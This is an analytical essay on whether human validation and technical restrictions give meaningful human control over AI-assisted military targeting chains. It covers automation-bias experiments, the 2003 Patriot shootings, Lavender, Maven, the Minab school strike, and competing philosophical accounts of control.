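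Several governments have promised that a human will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, even though warning times are short. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were party to neither of these joint statements.

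The two promises cover different parts of the chain. The three Western powers' promise extends to actions that inform the decision, so it could cover the assessment of a warning. Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision itself. Its wording would be satisfied by a leader who has a few minutes, a machine's assessment that missiles are coming and a short list of responses. Annett and Giordano's objection to late approval applies much more strongly to that leader than to an officer looking at a truck. Both promises are political, and no inspectors check them.

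### Automation that commanders can vary

*Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, a French opinion of 2025, moves away from fixed stages for human decisions. Its eighth principle is that the human decision should depend on the context and remain subordinate to the command's assessment of the situation. Its sixth recommendation is that AI technologies should, where appropriate, let commanders and their delegates vary the level of automation of certain functions.

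The committee expects armed forces to automate tasks to keep up the necessary speed and mass in high-intensity fighting, including during saturation attacks and against an enemy's automated systems. It says tools should be robust enough to propose reliable "solutions réflexes" (reflex solutions) when a decision-maker is overloaded. Its list of possible uses includes help with targeting, "voire le ciblage" (or even targeting itself).

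It also requires that humans alone assess the risk, and accept or refuse it, when a system supplies input for a decision. Decisions should be made at the right level and reported to the higher authority. Unlike the committee's 2021 opinion on lethal weapons, which fixed a framework that the machine could not leave, this approach allows people to change the framework quickly.

If a commander can switch off a validation stage, it is mandatory only until the commander decides otherwise. The opinion is compatible with the 2019 strategy if the security study determines which functions commanders may vary, and the words "certain functions" allow this reading. A study could allow a ship's captain to automate fire against incoming missiles but forbid anyone to automate the nomination of vehicles in a town as targets.

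Without such a list, the exception could cover most of the cases the rule is meant for. "High-intensity fighting" may describe an entire war, and nominations multiply during such fighting. If the example chain went from 293 nominations a day to 1,000, ten-minute checks would require 21 people. A commander with seven could cut each check to about three minutes, drop the checks, or limit the chain to the 336 nominations a day that seven people can examine for ten minutes each. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends mechanisms like this limit, including ways to slow a system down and what it calls tactical patience. Its advice is harder to follow when the unchecked nominations may include rocket launchers that are about to fire.

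Boardman and McNeish expect that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be difficult but necessary. Designers could do part of this work beforehand by giving each variable stage a few tested settings, each with a time limit. When the limit expires, the stage would return to full validation unless a commander renewed the change. A report to higher authority would then arrive while someone could still reverse the decision. The opinion calls for a report but doesn't say that the higher authority must agree first.

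Variable automation also affects the original risk analysis. If a commander may waive an officer's approval in battle, the developers should rate the classifier's criticality as though no approval were required.

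## How many machine errors human validators catch

A validation stage protects people only if the validators reject the machine's mistakes. The example chain nominates 293 objects a day, of which 95 are lawful targets and 198 are not. Suppose a careful validator approves 95% of the correct nominations and rejects 80% of the false ones. The validator then approves about 90 correct nominations and 40 false ones, so 70% of the approvals are correct. If a hasty validator rejects only 20% of the false ones, 158 get through and 36% of the approvals are correct, compared with 32% if there were no validator.

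| Validator | Correct nominations approved | False nominations approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Hasty: approves 95% of correct, rejects 20% of false | 90 | 158 | 36% |
| Careful: approves 95% of correct, rejects 80% of false | 90 | 40 | 70% |
| Distrustful: approves 50% of correct, rejects 90% of false | 48 | 20 | 71% |

The distrustful validator's approvals are as reliable as the careful one's, but the distrustful validator rejects half of the launchers that the classifier found, and those launchers can still fire. A command therefore has to measure how often its validators approve correct nominations as well as how often they reject false ones.

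The ratio of a validator's approval rate for correct nominations to their approval rate for false ones determines how much they improve the list. Before validation, the odds that a nomination is correct are 95 to 198, or 0.48. The careful validator approves 95% of correct nominations and 20% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 4.75 to 2.28, so about 70% of approved nominations are correct. The hasty validator multiplies the odds by only 1.19. Refusing half of all nominations at random would leave the share of mistakes unchanged.

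When lawful targets are very rare, even a careful validator would approve more false nominations than correct ones. In the district with only 10 lawful targets among 10,000 objects, the careful validator would approve about 9 correct nominations and 40 false ones a day, so only 18% of the approvals would be correct.

### Two checks on the same picture

Two validators who look at the same picture make some of the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of the 198 false nominations, multiplying the two rates gives about 8 that both miss, but the real number could be much higher.

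For example, 150 of the false nominations might be easy to recognise, with each validator missing 5% of them. The other 48 might be buses filmed from an angle that hides their windows, with each validator missing 67% of them. One validator would still let through about 40 in total, but two would let through about 22, nearly three times as many as the simple multiplication gives. The second validator would also reject some real targets. If each validator approves 95% of the correct nominations, both would approve only 86 of the 95.

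The same problem affects a single validator who checks a classifier. The classifier flagged these 198 objects because they look like launchers, so they are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. An analyst who misidentifies 5% of vehicles in general may misidentify far more than 5% of the flagged ones.

### What experiments have measured

Most of the evidence on how often people catch machine errors comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their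 answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was good. Participants' trust in the machine is also understandable, because most of them needed advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

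Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did better in the same experiment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 of them in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

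Cadets may have caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch answers. Cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. If they misidentified the same share in the easier rounds, they would have missed about 31% of the AI's errors. At that rate, validators would miss about 62 of the example chain's 198 false nominations.

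Kahn and colleagues also report how often people rejected correct AI advice, but their figure probably overstates distrust. They say both groups did so in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The researchers defined rejection as not switching, so they probably counted many people who had already given the right answer. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

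The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, so the cadets had three more years of experience with AI. The researchers believe military education helped, but they didn't test this.

People performed far worse in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

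When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory. Online it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box.

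By the same rough calculation as before, only about one in nine cadets who had the right answer changed it when the AI contradicted them. One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could look at the wings and tail again, while the symbol in the robot experiments had disappeared from the screen. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who changed their answers had been much less sure of them at first than people who kept theirs. They stress that their task doesn't resemble real targeting and that future studies should include experts.

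Experts can also miss machine errors, even with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

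The pessimistic assumption of a 20% catch rate therefore has some evidence behind it. Validators would let through about 159 of the 198 false nominations if they performed like the inexperienced radiologists, and about 108 if they performed like the very experienced ones. The comparison is loose because a mammogram rating has several possible values, while a nomination is a yes-or-no question.

The ten correct suggestions may have caused many of the mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This could cancel out the benefit of a better classifier. If engineers cut the example classifier's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5%, false nominations would fall from 198 to about 50 a day. But if the validators relaxed and their catch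 rate fell from 80% to 20%, about 40 would still get through, the same as before.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, another 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model still showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

Some people say they are much more suspicious of machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of how they act. They may also distrust a machine's ethics and still accept its identification of a vehicle as a launcher.

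None of these experiments reproduces months of wartime shifts. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites research showing that automation bias increases under the pressure and stress typical of warfare. Catch rates may therefore be lower in war than in the laboratory, although real analysts have more training and sometimes more evidence than the participants had.

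### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot's software, which relied on rules rather than machine learning, had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars), and the battery's crew believed the classification. In April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

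The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary. The US Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The crew also had little evidence beyond the software's label. British investigators found no firm sign that the Tornado's transponder had answered any query during the mission. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

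The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced four false alarms, almost half the number of real missiles. Crews had trained to expect missiles, but friendly aircraft were far more common.

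Validators can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If the Patriot crew had been more sceptical of their software, the Tornado's crew might have lived, but the same scepticism would not have saved the airliner. Both crews needed time and a separate source of information.

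### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system marks people as targets. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises allegations about the war in Gaza published by the magazines +972 and Local Call. One anonymous source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. The source reported usually spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Lavender reportedly made what its users regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, and sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

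Checking only a target's sex can't catch errors in which the target is a man. If a list of 1,000 people wrongly included 100, 10 of them women, the check could remove those 10 but would let the 90 men through. Spending 40 seconds on the same check wouldn't catch them either. At the reported error rate, a reviewer would also see nine correct names for every wrong one, and the mammogram experiment suggests that such a record encourages people to stop looking for errors.

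Another source told the magazines that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If this is true, reviewers had a reason to be less careful, regardless of their training.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's directives.

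Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If they're right, whoever set those levels made the main decision, rather than the reviewers, but that wouldn't by itself show that the reviews were thorough. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military hasn't published any.

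### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

The public record of American targeting is nearly as thin. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) notes that the number of strikes aided by Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, is still classified. Without that number and a count of the target nominations that people refused, nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate what share of machine errors human validators catch.

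A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows how hard it can be to define a machine error. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a companion article, describes the strike, which took place during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

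The detection was correct, because there was a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was in it and what they were doing. A test of Maven's detector would have counted this case as a success.

On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed scores of children. Just Security, a legal analysis site, reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. Officials have called an AI error unlikely. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

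The Minab strike is an example of several checks relying on the same data. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite images showed that new walls and a separate entrance had been added to the site. But reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared newer images with older ones. Adding more reviewers who relied on the same information would probably not have prevented the strike.

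The staff may have been warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said the targeting platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. It also cites a count of over 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the war.

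These accounts come largely from anonymous officials and early findings. In July, members of Congress called for the release of the inquiry's results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, the Pentagon was reportedly planning to withhold its report until after the November elections (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*).

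### Which remedies work

A popular proposal is to hide the machine's answer until the person has judged the case. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears, and cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust. But that experiment was about planning healthy meals. In the robot and aircraft experiments, everybody answered before seeing any advice, and many still changed correct answers after seeing it. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much the delay helped.

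The delay might catch more errors if validators could not revise their first answer. Suppose they are right 72% of the time before learning the machine's answer, as the laboratory participants were. If any disagreement stopped a nomination, they would approve about 68 of the 95 correct nominations and 55 of the 198 false ones. If they could reconsider after a disagreement, and changed their answer 58% of the time, they would approve about 84 correct nominations and 138 false ones. The figure of 138 is somewhat too high, because participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Even so, a command could prevent many false approvals by sending disagreements to someone else rather than back to the same person.

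Hiding the label is also difficult in practice, because a validator who receives only nominated objects can infer the label of each one. The command would have to mix in objects that the classifier had rejected, which would add work but might also reveal some missed targets.

A second reviewer needs the same protection, because a reviewer who can see a colleague's approval is likely to lean towards it. In the comparison between cadets and the public, advice from a human analyst changed answers almost as often as advice from an AI (6.1% against 6.5% for cadets, and 11.1% against 12.1% for the public). Across all 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey, people switched most often after advice from a human analyst with extensive training. The experiments don't show how many more errors two people catch when they work separately, but Minab suggests that this depends on whether they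 have different information.

Some people follow an adviser's recommendations less often when told that the adviser is still being tested. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that an adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets switched after 8.5% of the recommendations from tested advisers and 4.6% of those from advisers still in testing. The comparable members of the public switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. These statements described the adviser as a whole. A confidence score for each nomination could be more useful, but the experiments didn't test one, and a classifier's scores can be badly wrong in snow.

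Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people check the output themselves. The alerts reported at Minab apparently did not require this, since staff could continue without re-verifying anything. Software that blocked an old target until someone attached a recent image would be harder to ignore. The Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder mentions a similar idea, an automatic comparison with public maps that would send anomalies to a person. It might have helped at Minab, where public information showed a school, but nobody has published a measured catch rate for it.

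Training has the most evidence behind it, although much of that evidence is indirect. When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones. But that experience takes years to acquire, and the very experienced radiologists were still wrong in more than half of those cases. A short course in AI might be counterproductive, since a survey found that people with a modest background in AI changed their answers more often than people with almost none. However, the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

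Warning people that an AI could err did little to reduce their errors while they had its advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments published in 2026, participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one particular mix. Warned participants got 32% of those samples wrong, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people working without AI. The warning helped more in the second phase, when the advice was gone. Error rates on the same mix were then 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones. The warning seems to have made people less likely to learn the AI's mistake, even though they had mostly followed its advice while they had it.

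A command can test whether any of this works for its own staff by inserting nominations it knows to be false. Airport security similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Even 20 planted errors would almost always distinguish a validator who catches 80% from one who catches 20%. Measuring the rate more precisely takes more planted errors. If a validator catches 40 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

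The planted cases must resemble the mistakes the classifier really makes. A picture of a tractor labelled as a launcher would test only whether the validator was paying attention. A bus filmed from a bad angle is a much better test, preferably if the correct answer is available elsewhere, such as in an older image or from someone who knows the road. The software must also remove every planted nomination before it can become an order, including those that validators approve.

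Planting errors may also improve vigilance, because validators would know that some nominations were false. There appear to be no published results from targeting staff on either vigilance or catch rates. This is surprising, since armed forces could run the test with software and pictures they already have.

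## Whether the measures amount to meaningful human control

Some people would object to the example chain even if validators caught every false nomination, because they want a person to judge each attack or answer for it. States agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this agreement goes no further, and that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what such control requires.

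Whether the two French measures amount to meaningful human control therefore depends on which account of control one accepts and on the details of the chain, so it helps to compare three versions of the chain.

- Restriction only: The ministry bars online learning, so the classifier stays as engineers tested it, and allows only hand-written rules for nominations. A commander sets the area, the hours and the type of target and starts the chain, which then attacks without anyone approving a particular vehicle.
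- Validation only: Developers may use any technique, including a classifier that keeps learning in service. An officer must approve each attack, with ten minutes and the original video to do it.
- Both: The ministry imposes the restrictions, and the officer approves each attack.

### Five accounts of control

Article 36 (2016) asks for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its users, timely human judgement with some potential to intervene, and accountability. Accountability covers the commander and the people who produce the weapon and the information.

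The group wants this control over each attack because the law of armed conflict gives duties to the people who plan or decide on an attack, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack in certain circumstances. In the group's view, machines can't apply the law. A weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, for example, is only carrying out a process that a commander anticipated.

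Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from weapons already in use and concluded, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, that such control has three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, ensure effective control. By this standard, someone who presses a fire button whenever a light bulb comes on does not have meaningful control, but a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range does. The pilot depends entirely on sensors and computers, but combines what they show with knowledge of the weapon and the situation.

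*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The paper adapts this into two conditions for machines. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing means that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what is going on. That understanding can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.

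Merel Ekelhof looks for control in the whole military organisation. Wood (2026), in a paper on autonomous weapons, cites her for the point that operating procedures, limits on deployment and targeting parameters create complex and sometimes distributed forms of control. In a planned air strike, for example, lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target, and the pilot carries out the mission. An organisation would pass a test based on this account only if people made every decision that matters and someone was accountable for each one.

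*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier ideas into a framework with five main parts: awareness of the weapon and the situation, weaponeering (choosing and setting up a suitable weapon), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness helps people choose the weapon and limit the context. Awareness and a limited context let them predict what will happen, and accountability depends on the other four parts. An officer who misunderstands the weapon will therefore have trouble with every later part.

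| Account | Restriction only | Validation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails: nobody judges the individual attack | Fails: the technology is unpredictable | Passes if people answer for the whole chain |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes for a narrow mission in a well-understood place | Fails: tests don't cover the system in use | Passes if the officer has proper training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking, can pass tracing | Can pass tracking, doubtful on tracing | Can pass both |
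| Ekelhof | Doubtful: nobody decides what a particular vehicle is | Doubtful: nobody answers for what the classifier has learned | Passes if the earlier decisions also have owners |
| Kwik | Passes if the commander knows the area and limits the chain to it | Fails on predictability | Passes with the same limits on area and time |

### A predictable chain with nobody judging the attack

If techniques are restricted but no human validates the output, the commander can still predict how often the chain will be wrong. The classifier stays the same, so in familiar conditions the commander can expect about six false nominations during the two-hour search described earlier. But nobody knows which vehicles will be wrongly nominated, and nobody looks at them before the chain attacks. The commander has estimated an error rate but hasn't judged whether each particular vehicle is a target. Article 36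 requires that judgement for every attack.

The result under Horowitz and Scharre's standard depends on where the chain is used. A commander who expects six attacks on civilian vehicles has enough information to see that starting the chain would be very hard to defend as lawful. In a desert where surveillance has found no civilian traffic, the expected number may be close to zero, and the same commander could make an informed decision to start the same chain. The restriction doesn't make a bad mission acceptable, but it helps in both cases because a classifier that kept changing would give the commander no reliable estimate.

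The tracking condition is harder to meet. Suppose the crew of a real launcher climbs out and waves a white flag. Any soldier watching would see a reason to stop, but the chain has no rule about white flags, so it attacks. Engineers could add that rule and then meet another case they hadn't thought of. The tracing condition is easier to meet with restricted techniques, since one engineer wrote the nomination rule, an official approved the classifier, and a commander chose the area.

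### Approving without understanding

If human validation is the only measure, the officer can see the scene but may know very little about the machine. Suppose the classifier learns overnight from a batch of approvals and starts to label refrigerated lorries as launchers. In the morning the officer sees a long vehicle under a tarpaulin, labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.9. The officer remembers that the classifier did well in last month's tests, but the overnight update has in effect made it a different classifier. The officer therefore gives the label more weight than it deserves, even though the decision is a conscious one.

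If the video shows what the vehicle is, the officer doesn't need to understand the classifier to judge that vehicle. A good independent check makes the inner workings of the software much less important. It is also why validation can satisfy the tracking condition, since the whole chain, including the officer, can respond to a white flag.

But the officer checks only what the classifier lists. If the classifier stops recognising launchers of a certain type, or draws nearly all its nominations from one district, the officer has no way to know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a person in the loop may be able to influence some parts of a process but not others that are morally more important. In this case, no one controls what the classifier learns, even though the officer makes the final decision.

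These verdicts depend on the officer having ten minutes and the original video. With 20 seconds and a cropped picture, the officer would resemble the person watching the light bulb, and validation would add almost no human control under any of the five accounts. The French strategy's wording would allow approval under either set of conditions.

Using both measures removes the main failures, because engineers test a classifier that stays the same and an officer judges each attack. Several accounts of meaningful human control also require training, limits on area and time, and the accountability of people earlier in the chain. Neither measure provides these, so a ministry could adopt both in full and still fail to meet those accounts' requirements.

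### Who answers for a mistaken approval

A common argument for validation is that it preserves responsibility. An identifiable officer approved the attack at a recorded time, so investigators know where to start. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) include accountability among three functions of human control. Control must act as a fail-safe that prevents breaches of the law, serve as a "catalyst for accountability", and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's life, physical integrity and property.

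Critics fear that validation instead makes the officer take the blame for other people's choices. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a bus after looking at it for 20 seconds. A commander set the time limit, a planner chose the classifier's threshold, and an official allowed a neural network in that function, but only the officer's name is on the approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming an officer who lacked these is unfair, and a court may not convict the officer, who could still be disgraced.

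Operators can also have an incentive to follow the system's recommendations. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that operators who override a system take personal blame if the override goes wrong, while those who follow a harmful recommendation can blame the AI. An officer who expects trouble only for refusing recommendations will approve too many. This problem and the opposite one may exist in the same army, depending on whom it punishes after a mistake.

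Horowitz and Scharre reasonably propose holding each person accountable for their own part. If the video showed passengers at the windows of the bus and the officer had ten minutes to watch it, the officer should answer for approving the attack. If the officer had 20 seconds and no video, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed or ordered that procedure. This only works if the chain also records decisions about thresholds, time limits and permitted techniques, which are often made months before the attack by people who never see the target.

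*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in the design of human oversight: restricting what overseers can do may improve safety, but it also weakens the link between their actions and the outcome, and in extreme cases turns them into scapegoats. The dilemma matters less when software stops an officer from approving any attack within 300 metres of a hospital, since the officer rarely needs that option. But if the officer can approve attacks freely and needs a superior's code for each refusal, the software takes away the choice for which the officer is supposedly responsible.

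### Control without live intervention

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch. They exercise it beforehand, through the hardware they choose, the area and hours they set, and the features the weapon must detect before it attacks. One of the paper's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. (Some farmers do harvest at night, so the commander also needs to know the season.)

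In this view, people exercise meaningful control by setting the policy the weapon follows. Requiring direct control over each individual attack would amount to a ban. It would rule out missile defences that have to act faster than people can, and perhaps weapons that scatter several warheads over an area. Horowitz and Scharre made a similar complaint about the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers and campaigners that in 2014 called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. They argued that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a projectile such as a rock cannot be called back once it is thrown.

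One weakness of the comparison with a rock is that a rock lands within seconds, while a munition may search for two hours as the commander's information gets steadily worse. The group Article 36 takes account of this by suggesting that a system operating for longer may need some capacity for timely intervention. It also argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control.

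The underlying disagreement is about what counts as one attack. Both sides accept that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects. Wood uses this to argue that a commander needn't approve each strike. Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will broaden the concept of an attack until one legal judgement covers a whole operation. If the two-hour search in the earlier example lasted a week, the chain would examine 8,600 civilian vehicles and wrongly flag about 172 under one approval. Legal reviews of new weapons might not prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying rules that the weapons had already loosened.

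Critics can also object that Wood's standard is so easy to meet that it leaves the term without content. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently and criminally. Wood also rejects the tracking condition with the example of an office thermostat, which remains under its owner's control even if it makes the room too cold for a visitor with a medical condition. The example shows that people can control a device that responds to no moral reasons, but not that such control is enough for killing people, which is the question the word "meaningful" was meant to raise.

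Still, Wood's standard excludes some systems. The people using a weapon must be competent and able to foresee what it will do. Wood also assumes that humans have ultimate control over the weapon's programs, which rules out learning in the field. Wood therefore treats a restriction on such learning as a precondition of control, but a validation stage before each strike as optional.

Wood is more worried about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons. A "will-extending" system carries out what a person has already decided, while a "will-offloading" system leads the person to adopt the machine's decision. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to think in advance about targets, bystanders and limits. An analyst who receives a list of targets starts from the machine's answer and may simply agree with it. By this reasoning, a chain that includes human approval before every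 strike can involve less human control than one with no such approval.

This is a useful warning, but the contrast isn't as sharp as Wood suggests. If a busy commander accepts the area and target settings that planning software proposes, the autonomous weapon is also carrying out a machine's decision. An analyst who watches the video before seeing the label can reach an independent judgement. Wood acknowledges that design and training affect how people use decision support. The order in which people see information seems to matter more than whether the system is officially a weapon.

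### The extended control problem

Amoroso and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about decision support by considering speed. They describe an "extended" problem of meaningful human control, in which people formally make every decision but can still lose control. Sometimes the situation itself leaves them too little time, and sometimes the organisation creates the shortage.

Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as their example of an inherent shortage of time, since a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. AI might process sensor data faster and so give leaders more time to decide. But staff would still have to check each warning, because they can't tell from a system's high average accuracy whether a particular warning is false. The system may also make errors that no person would make, and its reasoning may be opaque. If the software saved two minutes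 but its warning took five minutes longer to check than a conventional one, leaders would have three minutes less. The argument depends on AI warnings taking longer to check than conventional ones, and Amoroso and colleagues don't measure that difference.

An organisation can create its own shortage of reviewers, as the allegations about Israeli targeting in Gaza illustrate. One anonymous source said that automation had increased the output of targets "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". At that rate, an army would need 730 times as many reviewers to spend as long on each target as before. Whether or not the disputed figures are right, any army that automated target nomination and left the number of reviewers almost unchanged would have less time to review each target.

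Time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on quick impressions. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on people's tendency to treat the information they can see as all there is. The officer has the list of nominations in front of them, while the reasons to doubt it may be in a file that takes five minutes to find. The machine's answer also acts as an anchor, keeping later judgements close to it.

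They therefore propose a separate condition for decision-support systems. People must be able to assess whether the system's perceptions are accurate, make well-informed judgements about its recommendations, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. To allow this, designers should slow the system down at high-stakes decisions, commanders should define who is responsible for what, and training should teach users to question the output. An officer with ten minutes and the original video could meet this condition for a parked vehicle, but an officer with 20 seconds couldn't, even with an old, thoroughly tested classifier.

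A fighter pilot may also have only seconds to decide, and Horowitz and Scharre consider that control meaningful. A short decision time alone therefore can't make control meaningless, and a sensible time limit depends on what the person has to find out. The pilot has trained for the decision and has to answer a fairly narrow question about an aircraft. But an officer with 20 seconds to decide whether somebody belongs to an armed group faces a question that an analyst might need days to answer.

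### Command instead of control

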